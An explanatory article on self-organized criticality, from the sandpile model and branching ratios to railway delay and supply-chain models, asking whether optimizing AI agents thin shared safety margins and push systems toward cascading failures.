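# Self-organized criticality and cascading failure among optimizing AI agents

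## Avalanches, critical points and the argument about AI agents

Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some systems to move, through their own dynamics, to a state where a small disturbance can set off a chain reaction of any size. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in 1987 with a computer model of a sandpile. Other researchers have since applied it to earthquakes, solar flares, forest fires and economies, and more recently to groups of AI agents.

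In AI, the idea bears on whether agents that each do their job well can make the system they share prone to large failures. An optimizing agent here is a program that chooses actions to raise its own score, profit or success rate. It may follow fixed rules, learn from experience or run on a language model. A shared system is a market, network or service that many agents use and whose stability depends on their combined actions.

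Two very simple programs can start this kind of trouble. In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the episode as amusing and harmless. The flash crash of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, was serious and harmful. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network of agents.

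If the system showed self-organized criticality, the agents' own optimizing would bring it to a state in which failures can spread any distance. This is stronger than saying that failures can spread. Stating it precisely requires a model and one number.

### The sandpile

*Self-Organized Criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987) describes a grid of cells, each holding a whole number of grains. Strictly, the number stands for the local slope of the pile, but the arithmetic is the same. In the usual version, one grain at a time falls on a random cell. A cell with three grains or fewer is stable. A cell that reaches four topples, losing one grain to each of its four neighbors. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are gone. The next grain falls only after toppling has stopped and every cell is stable.

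Here is one avalanche on a three-by-three grid, after a grain has landed on the central cell and raised its count from three to four. The cells about to topple are in bold.

| | Grain added | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 3 2 | 3 **4** 2 | **4** 0 **4** | 0 2 0 | 1 2 0 |
| Middle row | 2 **4** 3 | 3 0 **4** | 3 2 0 | **4** 2 1 | 0 3 1 |
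| Bottom row | 2 0 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 1 3 | 2 1 3 | 3 1 3 |

The center topples first and raises the cells above it and to its right to four grains. Those two topple together, which overloads both upper corners. The corners lose half their grains over the edge, but the upper left one also passes a grain to the cell below it, which topples in the fourth round and leaves the grid stable. An avalanche is the complete cascade from its trigger to its end, and its size is the number of topplings, in this case six. Manna's *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* illustrates the model with an avalanche of the same size and duration on a grid of the same dimensions.

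If the grain had landed on the empty cell in the bottom row, that cell would have gone from zero to one and nothing else would have happened. The same disturbance to the same grid can have very different effects depending on where it lands. Seven of the 21 grains left the grid during the avalanche, so the next few grains will mostly do little, and the load will build up again.

On a large grid that starts out nearly empty, the early avalanches are all small. Their range widens as grains accumulate, until on average one grain leaves for every grain that arrives. Bak and colleagues measured avalanches in this state on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, averaging over 200 runs. The frequency of avalanches of size S was proportional to about 1/S^0.98, a relationship physicists call a power law. Going from ten to a hundred topplings makes an avalanche rarer by the same factor as going from a hundred to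 a thousand, so avalanches have no typical size, and only the dimensions of the grid set an upper limit. Later simulations gave somewhat steeper exponents for the two-dimensional pile, between 1.20 and 1.29 in the estimates that Manna collects.

Not every cell in this state is about to topple, as *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) explains. The average cell in the two-dimensional pile holds 17/8 grains, or 2.125, well below the stable maximum of three. Checking the cells one at a time would show plenty of room for more grains, but how far an avalanche spreads depends on how the nearly full cells connect.

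Real granular material does not always behave as the sandpile model predicts. Manna describes three experiments. In a slowly rotating drum, the flow of grains fluctuated at a characteristic frequency and did not show the expected power law. Sand dropped on a disc followed the predicted pattern in small piles but not in large ones. Rice behaved as predicted when the grains were long and thin, but not when they were rounder. So a system can have thresholds, slow loading and avalanches without being critical, and the shape of the grains can determine whether it is. Applying the idea to software raises the same difficulty.

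### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, R, is a common measure of cascades in very different systems. It is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. In an epidemic, the events are infections and R is the reproduction number. In a market, the events might be forced sales, and in a computer network, they might be failures of servers that take over the work of others.

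Suppose that R is constant. One initial event triggers R others on average, those trigger R² more, and the expected size of the whole avalanche is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

The average avalanche has two events at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026), a physicist's review of instability in economies, cites estimates of R near 0.9 for price increases that spread from firm to firm. At that value, one firm's price increase starts an avalanche of ten increases on average, including its own.

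The sum grows without limit as R approaches 1. This value is the critical point, which separates subcritical systems, where cascades die out, from supercritical ones, where they can grow forever. Most cascades may die out even in a supercritical system. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when many possible targets each run a small independent risk, about 82% of cascades still die out at R = 1.1. The other 18% would never end in an unlimited system, but in a real one they stop when nothing is left to fail.

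Averages hide the part that matters for safety. The next table gives the share of very large avalanches, again for Poisson triggering.

| R | Average size | Larger than 100 events | Larger than 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | no finite average | 8% | 0.8% |

When R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, each event triggers an average of only 0.09 more events, which would be hard to notice in any single incident. Yet the share of avalanches with more than 10,000 events rises from practically zero to about one in 600. The typical avalanche barely changes, and even at the critical point, half of all avalanches consist of one or two events.

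At R = 1 the sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2. Because the frequency of size S falls as S^(−3/2), the share of avalanches larger than S falls as one over the square root of S. That is why raising the bar a hundredfold, from 100 events to 10,000, cuts the share only tenfold. Just below the critical point, Bouchaud writes the distribution as

P(S) ∝ S^(−3/2) exp(−ε²S), with ε = 1 − R.

The second factor is a cutoff. It leaves small avalanches alone and suppresses those much larger than 1/ε², which is 100 at R = 0.9 and 10,000 at R = 0.99. (The exact cutoff depends on how the number of triggered events varies, but it always moves out in this way.)

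Treating an avalanche as a queue of events, handled one at a time, explains the exponent. Each event leaves the queue and adds whatever events it triggers, and the avalanche ends when the queue is empty. At R = 1 the queue is as likely to drift up as down, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that the gambler is first ruined at step S falls as S^(−3/2), and so does the chance that an avalanche contains S events. This reasoning does not depend on what the events are, and *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) confirms by calculation and simulation that two different triggering rules give the same law.

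The exponent of 3/2 depends on each event in a cascade affecting new targets, as in a branching process. A sandpile avalanche can return to a cell that has already toppled, which is why the two-dimensional pile has an exponent nearer 1.2 or 1.3. The value 3/2 is therefore a reference point for densely connected systems rather than a universal signature of criticality.

### What "self-organized" adds to "critical"

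R = 1 is a single value on a continuous scale, and nothing so far explains why a system should be there. In ordinary physics, an experimenter has to bring a material to its critical point by carefully setting the temperature or pressure. Bak and colleagues claimed that the sandpile reaches its critical point without outside tuning, from almost any starting condition, and returns to it after a disturbance. "Self-organized" means that the system's own dynamics bring it to the critical point, which is then called an attractor.

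How they do it is clearest in a stripped-down version by Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*. They noticed a gap in earlier theory, which had described sandpile avalanches as a branching process at R = 1 without saying what put R there. In their model an active site topples with probability p and activates two others, so that R = 2p and the critical value of p is one half. An avalanche can run for at most n generations before it reaches the edge. After each avalanche p changes by the rule

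p(next) = p + (1 − σ)/N,

where N is the number of sites and σ the number of grains that left over the edge. One grain always comes in. If none goes out, the pile is slightly fuller and p rises. If more than one goes out, p falls. The average outflow is (2p)^n, which for large n is close to zero when p is below one half and enormous when p is above it. So p climbs whenever it is low and drops sharply whenever it is high, and it settles at one half. In their simulations it did so from both sides, with fluctuations that shrank as the system grew.

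Self-organized criticality arises from a steady pressure that loads the system and a release that stays small below the critical point and becomes strong above it. Bouchaud sees the same structure in an epidemic. Containment lowers the reproduction number R when cases surge, and complacency lets it rise when they subside, so R hovers around 1.

The loading must also be slow compared with the avalanches, or the avalanches merge into continuous activity. Watkins and colleagues hypothesize that thresholds, distinct avalanches and this separation of time scales are together sufficient for self-organized criticality. The condition that grains leave only at the edge of the grid is easier to violate. According to the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), the sandpile's critical state breaks down if grains have even a small chance of vanishing inside the grid, but Manna reports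 that the state can survive some kinds of slow loss.

The idea's popularity has also led to exaggerated claims. Watkins and colleagues separate the core claim, that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, from the much broader claim that self-organized criticality causes all power laws, which they regard as long refuted. They wrote in 2015 that even the core claim had been unambiguously confirmed only in computer models. A power law in a record of failures is therefore weak evidence of self-organized criticality by itself, and it takes further tests to tell what produced it.

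A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are far more common than under a bell curve. Several other mechanisms also produce large failures. In a common-cause failure, the same problem hits many parts at once, as when a faulty update reaches every machine, so no part needs to trigger another. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system jumps to a different state and does not return when the pressure eases slightly. Highly optimized tolerance describes a design fitted so closely to expected disturbances that it is fragile to unexpected ones. Near certain thresholds, systems take longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down that may give advance warning.

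### The argument about AI agents

The case for expecting self-organized criticality among AI agents rests on four premises.

1. Optimizing agents reduce safety margins, the spare capacity, time, stock or capital that absorbs a disturbance before it spreads.
2. These reductions add up to a loss of stability that no single agent pays for.
3. Some feedback holds the system near its critical point, so that it neither stops well short nor runs far past.
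4. AI agents strengthen these tendencies through their speed, their number, their similarity and the new connections they create.

If all four hold, shared systems full of AI agents will tend to sit where avalanches of all sizes occur.

Safety margins lower R. A factory with a week's stock of parts can absorb a three-day delay, but a factory with only two days' stock passes the delay on. Margins cost money every day and are rarely needed, so any agent rewarded for its score or profit has an obvious reason to cut them. Bouchaud, writing about firms and banks rather than AI, says that "efficiency-seeking behaviour continually erodes the safety margins that keep the system stable", and credits the economist Hyman Minsky with having seen this long before.

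The arithmetic of the branching ratio, R, shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose a thousand agents share a system at R = 0.89, and each trims its margin enough to raise R by 0.0001. None of them could detect the effect of its own cut, but together the cuts raise R to 0.99 and the average avalanche from nine events to a hundred. Each agent keeps all of its saving and bears, on average, about a thousandth of the added damage. A long record of harmless cuts is also weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because moving R from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average avalanche only from 2 events to 2.5.

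An informal version of the argument predates the current wave of AI agents. Eric Raymond (2022), in *moloch and the sandpile catastrophe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the pursuit of efficiency had left world food supplies without reserves and that complex systems in general move towards the sandpile's condition. When a reader asked for a causal explanation, Raymond answered that in an economy with reliable trade, investors treat reserves as waste and favor companies that cut them. This explains well why margins shrink, but not why they would stop shrinking at the critical point, and Raymond describes the resulting systems as supercritical rather than critical.

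AI adds risk partly because models can be copied. Hammond and colleagues point out that a trained model can run in millions of instances. Many agents in a shared system may therefore have the same weaknesses, and an input that causes one to fail is likely to cause the rest to fail. This similarity makes common-cause failures more likely even without a cascade, and it raises R where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Hammond and colleagues list the spread of errors through networks, correlated failures, feedback loops and sudden shifts in collective behavior among the risks of multi-agent systems. AI agents can also act so fast that a cascade may be over before a person can interrupt it, and an agent that can use many services links services that were previously unconnected.

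Some writers on AI governance already assume that coupled systems drift towards states in which small disturbances trigger avalanches of all sizes. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for how companies should control their AI agents, attributes this drift to self-organized criticality and calls the theory directly relevant to fleets of agents. The theory is relevant, but the drift still has to be demonstrated. *World Model Science* (2026) reports 22 experiments on language-model agents working through long tasks. Under increasing stress, the agents' errors changed from local slips to persistent ones that spread through whatever depended on them, but the experiments did not find a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Bouchaud favors the idea for economies but concedes that there is "no smoking gun".

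The argument depends most on the feedback in the third premise, which is also the easiest part to overlook. Without it, agents could still erode margins, with nobody paying for the combined effect and AI speeding up the process, but nothing would hold the system at the critical point. Erosion might stop at R = 0.7, because the remaining margins are cheap or the law requires them, and the average avalanche would have about three events. Or erosion might carry the system far past the critical point during a quiet period, so that the next disturbance brings down most of it at once. Both systems would be more fragile than before, and the second would be very dangerous, but neither would be self-organized critical.

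A system that overshoots should show long calm and then a collapse, with few medium-sized failures to learn from, while a system held near R = 1 should produce failures of every size in regular proportion. Without the feedback, a regulator who makes every agent hold more in reserve gains a lasting improvement. With the feedback, the same measure shrinks the avalanches for a while, but continued loading returns the system to its earlier state unless the regulator also changes what loads it.

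## How optimizing agents use up shared safety margins

The erosion of safety margins would move a shared system towards its critical point. The usual example is just-in-time supply, in which parts arrive shortly before a manufacturer needs them instead of waiting in a warehouse. In 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for cars, carmakers let their contracts with chip factories lapse, expecting to buy again later on the same terms. By the time demand returned, the factories had switched to more profitable products, and the carmakers had too few chips in stock to keep producing while they waited.

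The reader who asked Raymond for a causal explanation of such failures also objected that large connected systems might fail at every scale for other reasons. That objection matters in cases like the chip shortage, which low inventories made worse but which began with a shock that hit every carmaker at once. A shock that large can do great damage even in a system far from a critical point.

Several models now show what a causal account must: how small, independent disturbances become system-wide when margins are thin, and at what point this happens. The models come from an overlapping group of researchers that includes Bouchaud, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

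### Delays and time buffers

On 3 February 2012, winter weather caused scattered delays on the Dutch railways in the early morning. The delays worsened through the day until the operators lost track of the situation and a significant part of the network shut down. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) uses the episode to show how a railway's own operations can enlarge a local problem. A train often cannot leave until its crew arrives on another train, so delays pass from one to the next. Slack in the timetable and spare crews at stations absorb some delays, but both cost money, and an operator whose trains have been running well may cut back on them.

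Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, reduce this to one equation. The delay of task i in round t is

τᵢ(t) = [max τⱼ(t − 1) − B]⁺ + εᵢ(t).

The maximum runs over the K tasks of the previous round that task i must wait for, so only the latest of them matters. B is the buffer, the lateness that the schedule can absorb. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, so unused buffer does not carry over. The last term is a new delay within the task itself, such as a jammed door.

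Suppose three trains, X, Y and Z, run repeatedly. Each run waits for that train's previous run and for one other train. X waits for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X. The table shows how the same new delays, in minutes, affect two timetables.

| Round | New delays (X, Y, Z) | Lateness with a 3-minute buffer | Lateness with a 1-minute buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 5 | 6, 0, 7 |
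| 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 3 | 5, 8, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 8, 9, 6 |

In round 2, train X waits for its own previous run, which was six minutes late. A three-minute buffer absorbs half of that, but a new delay adds one minute, so X is four minutes late. The original disturbance reaches all three trains but shrinks as it spreads, and by round 4 no train is late enough to delay another. With a one-minute buffer, the same disturbances leave every train at least six minutes late.

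After the first round, the new delays average exactly one minute. A one-minute buffer would be borderline if each task waited for only one other, but it is too small when a task waits for two. That task always takes on the longer of the two delays, which on average is longer than a single delay.

For a very large network with randomly chosen dependencies, Moran and colleagues calculate how much buffer is enough. They assume that new delays follow an exponential distribution, here with a mean of one minute. The result comes from tracking long delays through one round. Suppose that the share of tasks more than x minutes late falls as e^(−αx) when x is large. Waiting for the latest of K tasks multiplies this share by about K, the buffer multiplies it by e^(−αB), and the new delays multiply it by 1/(1 − α). Delays remain stable only if the three factors cancel out:

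K e^(−αB) / (1 − α) = 1.

If B is large enough, some α between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. If B is too small, none does, and delays keep growing. The boundary is the critical buffer B_c, the larger solution of

B_c e^(1 − B_c) = 1/K.

Below it, the average delay grows by B_c − B minutes in every round.

| Tasks each task waits for (K) | Critical buffer, minutes | Growth per round with a 3-minute buffer |
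|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 2.68 | none |
| 5 | 3.99 | 0.99 minutes |
| 10 | 4.89 | 1.89 minutes |
| 20 | 5.74 | 2.74 minutes |

A three-minute buffer is safe when each task waits for two others, but when each waits for five, the average delay reaches about an hour after 60 rounds. Adding connections can therefore make a buffer unsafe even if nobody shortens it. The threshold for a safe buffer is somewhat lower in smaller networks, but in simulations with 10,000 tasks per round, each waiting for five others, it is 3.67 minutes, still well above three.

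K increases with each new service that an AI agent has to wait for. Moran and colleagues name distributed computing systems and task schedulers among the possible applications of their model. The critical buffer grows only with the logarithm of K, so a modest amount of extra slack can make up for many new dependencies, provided that someone knows to add it.

When the buffer B is just above its critical value, delays stay finite but come in avalanches, which Moran and colleagues define as periods when the average delay exceeds B. In a simulation with K = 7 and a buffer less than 0.01 minutes above critical, one avalanche lasted 24,582 rounds, although the typical new delay was only a minute. Avalanche durations followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, as in the gambler's ruin problem.

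Moran and colleagues also ran the model on real networks, which are less regular than the artificial ones. Detailed data on links between firms are often proprietary or leave out inventories, so they used recorded contacts among pupils at a high school and among employees at a workplace. Both networks had a threshold, but it occurred at a smaller buffer and its onset was more gradual than in the artificial networks. The threshold therefore does not depend on a regular network, but the delays were simulated and neither network was a supply chain.

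*Systemic collapse emergence from climate-induced perturbations in transportation networks* (2026) describes another transport model with a similar threshold. The network absorbs weak stress completely, but above a certain level delays grow at a constant rate until everything jams. If the stress lasts only one working day, the final delay rises linearly with the strength of the stress. This suggests that a nightly pause can protect a railway whose buffer is too small for continuous operation, but automated services that run around the clock have no such pause.

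### Stocks and shortages

A stock of parts also protects against delays. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from late trains to missing goods. Each firm in the model makes one product from several inputs. No input can replace another, so the scarcest one limits output. Each firm's productivity fluctuates independently, with shocks of size σ. A firm orders what it needs for the next round plus a reserve, κ. With κ = 2, it could produce for three rounds without a delivery. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders divides its goods among customers in proportion to what they ordered.

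Martin and colleagues simulated 750 such firms, each with six suppliers and six customers, for 2,000 rounds. With small shocks and large reserves, shortages stayed local. With large shocks and small reserves, they spread until every firm's output fell practically to zero and never recovered. At κ = 2.6, the boundary between these outcomes lay near σ = 0.78. At that level, a negative shock of one standard deviation cuts a firm's productivity to less than half its usual level, so only severe shocks make a well-stocked economy collapse in this model. Total output became much more volatile as shock size approached the boundary, even though each shock hit only one firm.

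The boundary has a simple formula when goods spoil quickly and each firm has many suppliers. Let s be a firm's usable stock, as a multiple of its needs for one round. The stock allows a firm to produce up to s times what its scarcest input would otherwise permit, while the worst of K random shocks reduces output by a factor of about e^(−2σ√(ln K)). In each round, the output of the weakest firms, relative to the average, therefore changes by the factor

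γ = s e^(−2σ√(ln K)).

If γ is above 1, the weakest firms recover. If it is below 1, each shortage leads to a worse one. Setting γ = 1 gives the critical shock,

σ_c = ln s / (2√(ln K)).

With six suppliers and a stock of twice the round's needs, σ_c is about 0.26. Doubling σ squares the stock that firms need as a multiple of the round's needs, from 1.7 at σ = 0.2 to 2.9 at σ = 0.4. Extra inputs also raise the requirement, as extra dependencies do for trains, because they make it more likely that at least one input is badly short.

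An economy on the fragile side of this boundary can look healthy for many rounds before it collapses. The time to collapse is about σ_c/(σ − σ_c) rounds, so if shocks exceed the critical size by 1%, the collapse takes about a hundred rounds. The economy would also pass a stability test that applies the same small disturbance to every firm. Such a disturbance dies out even in the fragile region, because only uneven shocks start a cascade.

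Firms can also protect themselves by having more than one supplier for each input. Suppose a firm needs K inputs, can choose among M suppliers for each, and switches every round to the most productive one. While M is small, the critical shock grows as the square root of M. Once 2^M exceeds K, the fragile region disappears. A supplier's productivity falls in about half of all rounds, so all M suppliers of an input decline together with probability 1/2^M, and the firm expects this to happen to K/2^M of its inputs. With ten inputs, four suppliers for each bring this number below one.

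This result requires independent shocks and immediate switching, which Martin and colleagues call unrealistic. AI can make the switching condition more realistic, because software can change suppliers faster than a purchasing department and the switch only has to be quicker than the collapse. But AI can also make shocks less independent. Four suppliers that plan production with the same AI model may make the same mistake in the same round, and then they protect a customer little better than one supplier would. The formula also does not account for crowding, which occurs when many customers turn to the same alternative at once.

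In both models, the researchers set B and κ, so no agent decides how much margin to keep. Martin and colleagues argue that storage costs push firms towards the boundary, but acknowledge that their model omits these costs. The models therefore give much more direct support to the second premise, that small cuts can add up to instability, than to the first, that agents will make those cuts.

### A price at the edge of collapse

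Bouchaud describes a simpler case in which an agent does choose its own margin. The owner of a restaurant sets a price p, and customers prefer a full room. A customer comes if

h > p − Jφ,

where h is the value of the meal itself to that customer, φ is the share of seats filled, and J is the extra value of a full room.

Suppose 100 customers value the meal at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10, and a full room adds $20. At any price up to $20, everyone comes. At $21, the ten customers who value the meal at less than $1 stay away. The room is now 90% full, which adds only $18, so another 20 leave. That drives away 40 more, and then the last 30. The branching ratio is 2, because each departure causes two others until the room is empty. To bring anyone back, the owner has to cut the price below $10.

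The most profitable price is therefore the highest one before attendance collapses. Takings are $2,000 at $20 and nothing at $21. The room is as full at $20 as at $12, so attendance gives no warning of the collapse. A program that raised the price in small steps and watched the results would earn more with each step until the one that emptied the room.

This is a tipping point, with one complete collapse and no avalanches of intermediate size. It is still relevant to the first premise. The owner bears the whole loss, so the example shows that an optimizer can use up a safety margin that protects only itself because its data do not show where the edge is. An owner who knew J, or even suspected an edge, would have good reason to charge less. Highly optimized tolerance is a related way that optimization can lead to fragility.

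### Who pays for a thin margin

When an agent cuts a shared margin, the harm to others is an externality. The delay model can be used to estimate the harm to the agent itself. Suppose that in a large network, each task waits for two others and every operator keeps a five-minute buffer, well above the critical value of 2.68 minutes. If one operator cuts its buffer to four minutes, it saves a minute on every run, and its own average delay rises by only about a second and a half, because the tasks it waits for are rarely more than four minutes late. The cut benefits the operator unless a minute of delay is over 40 times as bad for it as a minute of buffer. If all operators keep cutting until their buffers are down to two minutes, the average delay grows by about 41 seconds per round, without limit.

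Each further cut hurts an operator more, because everyone's predecessors are running later. Operators who care a great deal about punctuality will eventually stop cutting, but where they stop depends on how they themselves weigh delay against slack, and nothing in the model ties that point to the critical buffer. They might stop at four minutes or at two. Even careful operators cannot fully protect themselves, because delays that grow without limit eventually exceed any fixed buffer.

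Even an operator that wanted to account for the shared cost would struggle to estimate it. According to Moran and colleagues, firms plan mostly for their own operations and those of their direct suppliers and customers, and know much less about their suppliers' suppliers. But the critical buffer depends on the whole network.

A program that maximizes its own score faces the same incentive if the score includes its own costs and delays but nobody else's. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) warns operators and regulators that maximizing a quantity that leaves out resilience can have unintended consequences. Human operators also become complacent after a long calm and start to see safeguards as unjustified. A learning program can reach the same result without complacency. If its training data contain years of spending on unused stock and no crisis,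 the best policy on those data is to hold less stock.

### Evidence from firms

Direct measurements are scarce. Martin and colleagues cite research on French firms during the Covid-19 supply disruptions, which found that firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output than better-prepared ones. This confirms that safety margins absorb shocks, but it does not show how close the economy is to a critical boundary. It also shows that firms with thin margins bore part of the losses themselves, which gives them a reason to keep larger ones.

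Bankruptcy records cannot show that the economy is at a critical point, even if they contain the long calms and bursts of failures that the theory predicts. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) points out that self-organized criticality shares this pattern with intermittency, a broader kind of behavior in which a system alternates irregularly between quiet and active periods. In both, pressure builds slowly while buffers run down, so bursts of bankruptcies are compatible with the erosion of margins.

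Research still lacks measurements of a real system's safety margin over time, compared with an estimate of its critical value. Moran and colleagues call for empirical searches for signs of critical fragility in production data. Researchers could also record how much slack AI agents leave in schedules, stocks or capital as they learn, and whether they leave less when they share a system with competitors.

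### Reasons that margins might survive

Agents that plan far ahead may keep reserves because they expect to need them. After Covid-19 and the start of the war in Ukraine, some firms increased their safety margins by moving production closer to home and finding additional suppliers, even though this raised their costs. Moran and colleagues doubt that this caution would last through another long period without a crisis. Competition can also penalize caution, because a rival with smaller reserves reports better results every year until a crisis comes. The cautious company has to survive until then, and its investors have to be willing to wait.

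Contracts and insurance could make agents pay for the risk they create. A penalty for late delivery moves part of the cost back to the supplier that cut its buffer. Penalties work less well for losses several steps away, unless each contract passes on the penalties from the next. An insurer would also need to know the probability of a system-wide crisis. In some of the models that Bouchaud reviews, this probability depends exponentially on the underlying conditions, and he concludes that markets cannot price the risk efficiently. For example, if the annual probability is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, a 20% error in the exponent could put the estimate anywhere between one in 3,000 and one in 163,000, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a sensible premium. Ordinary, frequent disruptions are much easier to insure, so insurance may protect only the margins that matter for small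 failures.

Regulation can maintain or increase safety margins even when companies compete. After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules raised the minimum for banks' highest-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a buffer of 2.5%. In the United States, an airliner on a domestic flight must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the rules require one, and fly for another 45 minutes. Competition has not reduced these fuel minimums because no airline can gain an advantage by going below them.

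But a rule protects only the margin it covers. The fuel requirement does not set how much slack an airline must leave between flights, and Bouchaud includes airline schedules among the buffers that operators cut under competitive pressure. An optimizing agent that must keep one reserve can still cut another, and the shared system's stability may depend on the reserve that no rule covers.

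## What could hold a system at its critical point

Thinning margins alone would push a shared system past its critical point. If its agents raise the branching ratio R by 0.01 a month, starting at 0.8, R reaches the critical value of 1 after 20 months and 1.1 after 30. Keeping R near 1 requires a mechanism that counteracts this rise.

Buendía, di Santo and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition*, express such a mechanism in two equations. Let E be the load on a system, such as the average number of grains per cell in a sandpile, and let A be the share of the system that is failing at a given moment. Leaving out constants that do not affect the argument,

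dA/dt = (E − E_c)A − A²

dE/dt = h − gA.

In the first equation, failures multiply when the load is above a critical value E_c and die out when it is below. In the second, outside pressure adds load at rate h, and failures release it at a rate proportional to g. Load therefore rises when nothing is failing and falls when much is failing. The two processes balance at A = h/g and E = E_c + h/g. If g is a thousand times h, the load settles 0.001 above its critical value.

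### Staying near the threshold or passing through it

In the sandpile, the release comes from the same avalanche that crossed the threshold, so the pile cannot get far beyond it.

People's caution can keep an epidemic near its critical point, where each infected person infects one other on average (R = 1). *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) simulates ten million people who each have some probability of taking risks. That probability falls at every step in proportion to the share of the population that is infected, and rises when the person takes a risk and stays healthy. The disease came in three waves when the probability rose slowly and in nine when it rose four times as fast. With more waves, R averaged closer to 1 over the whole epidemic. When people did not react to infections, the disease spread in a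 single wave and ended after R had dropped below 1.

An average R of 1 is weak evidence that something holds the system at its critical point. Infections multiply while R is above 1 and shrink while it is below, so any long epidemic that ends with about as many cases as it started with must have an average R close to 1, even if R keeps swinging between 0.5 and 1.5. The shrinking waves in the simulation are stronger evidence, because they kept R closer to 1 until so few people were infected that random variation dominated. Operators of AI agents could create similar feedback by adding slack after each incident and trimming it when incidents become rare. In some models of power grids, upgrades after blackouts add slack and growing demand reduces it.

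When feedback arrives late and in one large step, a system spends little time near its critical point. Suppose that lenders cut their reserves through ten calm years until a crisis ruins many of them, and that regulators then impose large reserves and relax the rules over the following decade. R rises through 1 as the lenders cut their reserves, and falls back through 1 when the regulators respond to the collapse.

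Such cycles can also occur without delayed feedback if the system's threshold is a tipping point, where failures jump from almost none to very many. Buendía and colleagues show that slow loading and fast release then lead to repeated build-up and collapse, which they call self-organized bistability. Some avalanches still follow a power law, but much larger outbursts occur alongside them. *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (Muñoz, 2016) gives networks of nerve cells as an example. Bursts of activity in these networks normally follow a power law, but when the mechanisms that inhibit activity are weakened, very large bursts appear that would not be expected at criticality. According to Buendía and colleagues, self-organized bistability also explains experiments with real sandpiles better than self-organized criticality does.

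### Losses and background loading

Besides slow loading and fast release, self-organized criticality usually requires that little of the load is lost as it spreads. Physicists disagreed for years about this condition because models of earthquakes and forest fires lose load at every step and still seemed critical. In *Self-organization without conservation*, Bonachela and Muñoz (2009) conclude that such systems only hover around the critical point.

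Losses affect how far avalanches must spread. Every grain that enters a pile must eventually leave, or the pile would keep filling up. If grains can leave only at the edge, some avalanches have to reach the edge, however large the pile is. But if one in a hundred moving grains vanishes on the way, an average avalanche has to move only a hundred grains to lose one, and avalanches can stay small in a pile of any size. Bonachela and Muñoz caution that the argument is incomplete for a pile without losses, because it could also empty itself in occasional avalanches that sweep the whole pile, as many real sandpiles do.

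In the branching model of Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, R settles at exactly 1 − ε instead of 1 if a share ε of the moving grains vanishes. A loss of 1% puts R at 0.99, and a loss of 10% puts it at 0.9.

Most shared systems have losses of this kind. When a server fails, its requests move to other servers, but some users give up instead of trying again. A late delivery may reach a customer who can wait. These abandoned requests and absorbed delays are like grains that vanish, and they keep R below 1.

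Agents can offset these losses by using up margins between cascades, as trees grow back between forest fires. Bonachela and Muñoz add such background loading to the branching model and show that R returns to 1 only if the loading exactly cancels the losses. The table gives solutions to their equation for a system of 65,535 sites that loses a quarter of its moving grains.

| Background loading, relative to the critical amount | Value at which R settles |
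|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| One tenth | 0.84 |
| Half | 0.95 |
| Exact | 1.00 |
| Double | 1.05 |
| Tenfold | 1.17 |

Nothing in the model sets the exact amount. But R changes slowly with loading, so a system can come fairly close to the critical point without precise tuning. Whether that is close enough depends on the purpose. At R = 0.84 the average avalanche has about six events, while at R = 1.17 more than a quarter of avalanches would spread through the whole system.

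The values in the table leave out fluctuations, which are large in this kind of system. In more detailed simulations by Bonachela and Muñoz, avalanches typically began with the load on the high side and ended with it on the low side. These swings shrink as the system grows if there are no losses, but stay wide at any system size when there are losses and background loading. A system that swings like this can produce something close to a power law over a limited range of avalanche sizes. It is also supercritical part of the time, when a disturbance can spread much further than it would just after a large failure.

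### Whether AI agents act too fast

Self-organized criticality requires loading to be slow relative to a second process. Buendía and colleagues write the ratio of the two speeds as h/g in their equations. The effect of fast AI agents therefore depends on which of the two processes they accelerate.

Suppose a company retrains its agents once a week, each time with slightly thinner margins, and a cascade among them lasts ten seconds. Loading is then about 60,000 times slower than release, so the two timescales are more clearly separated than they would be in a cascade that takes people days to work through.

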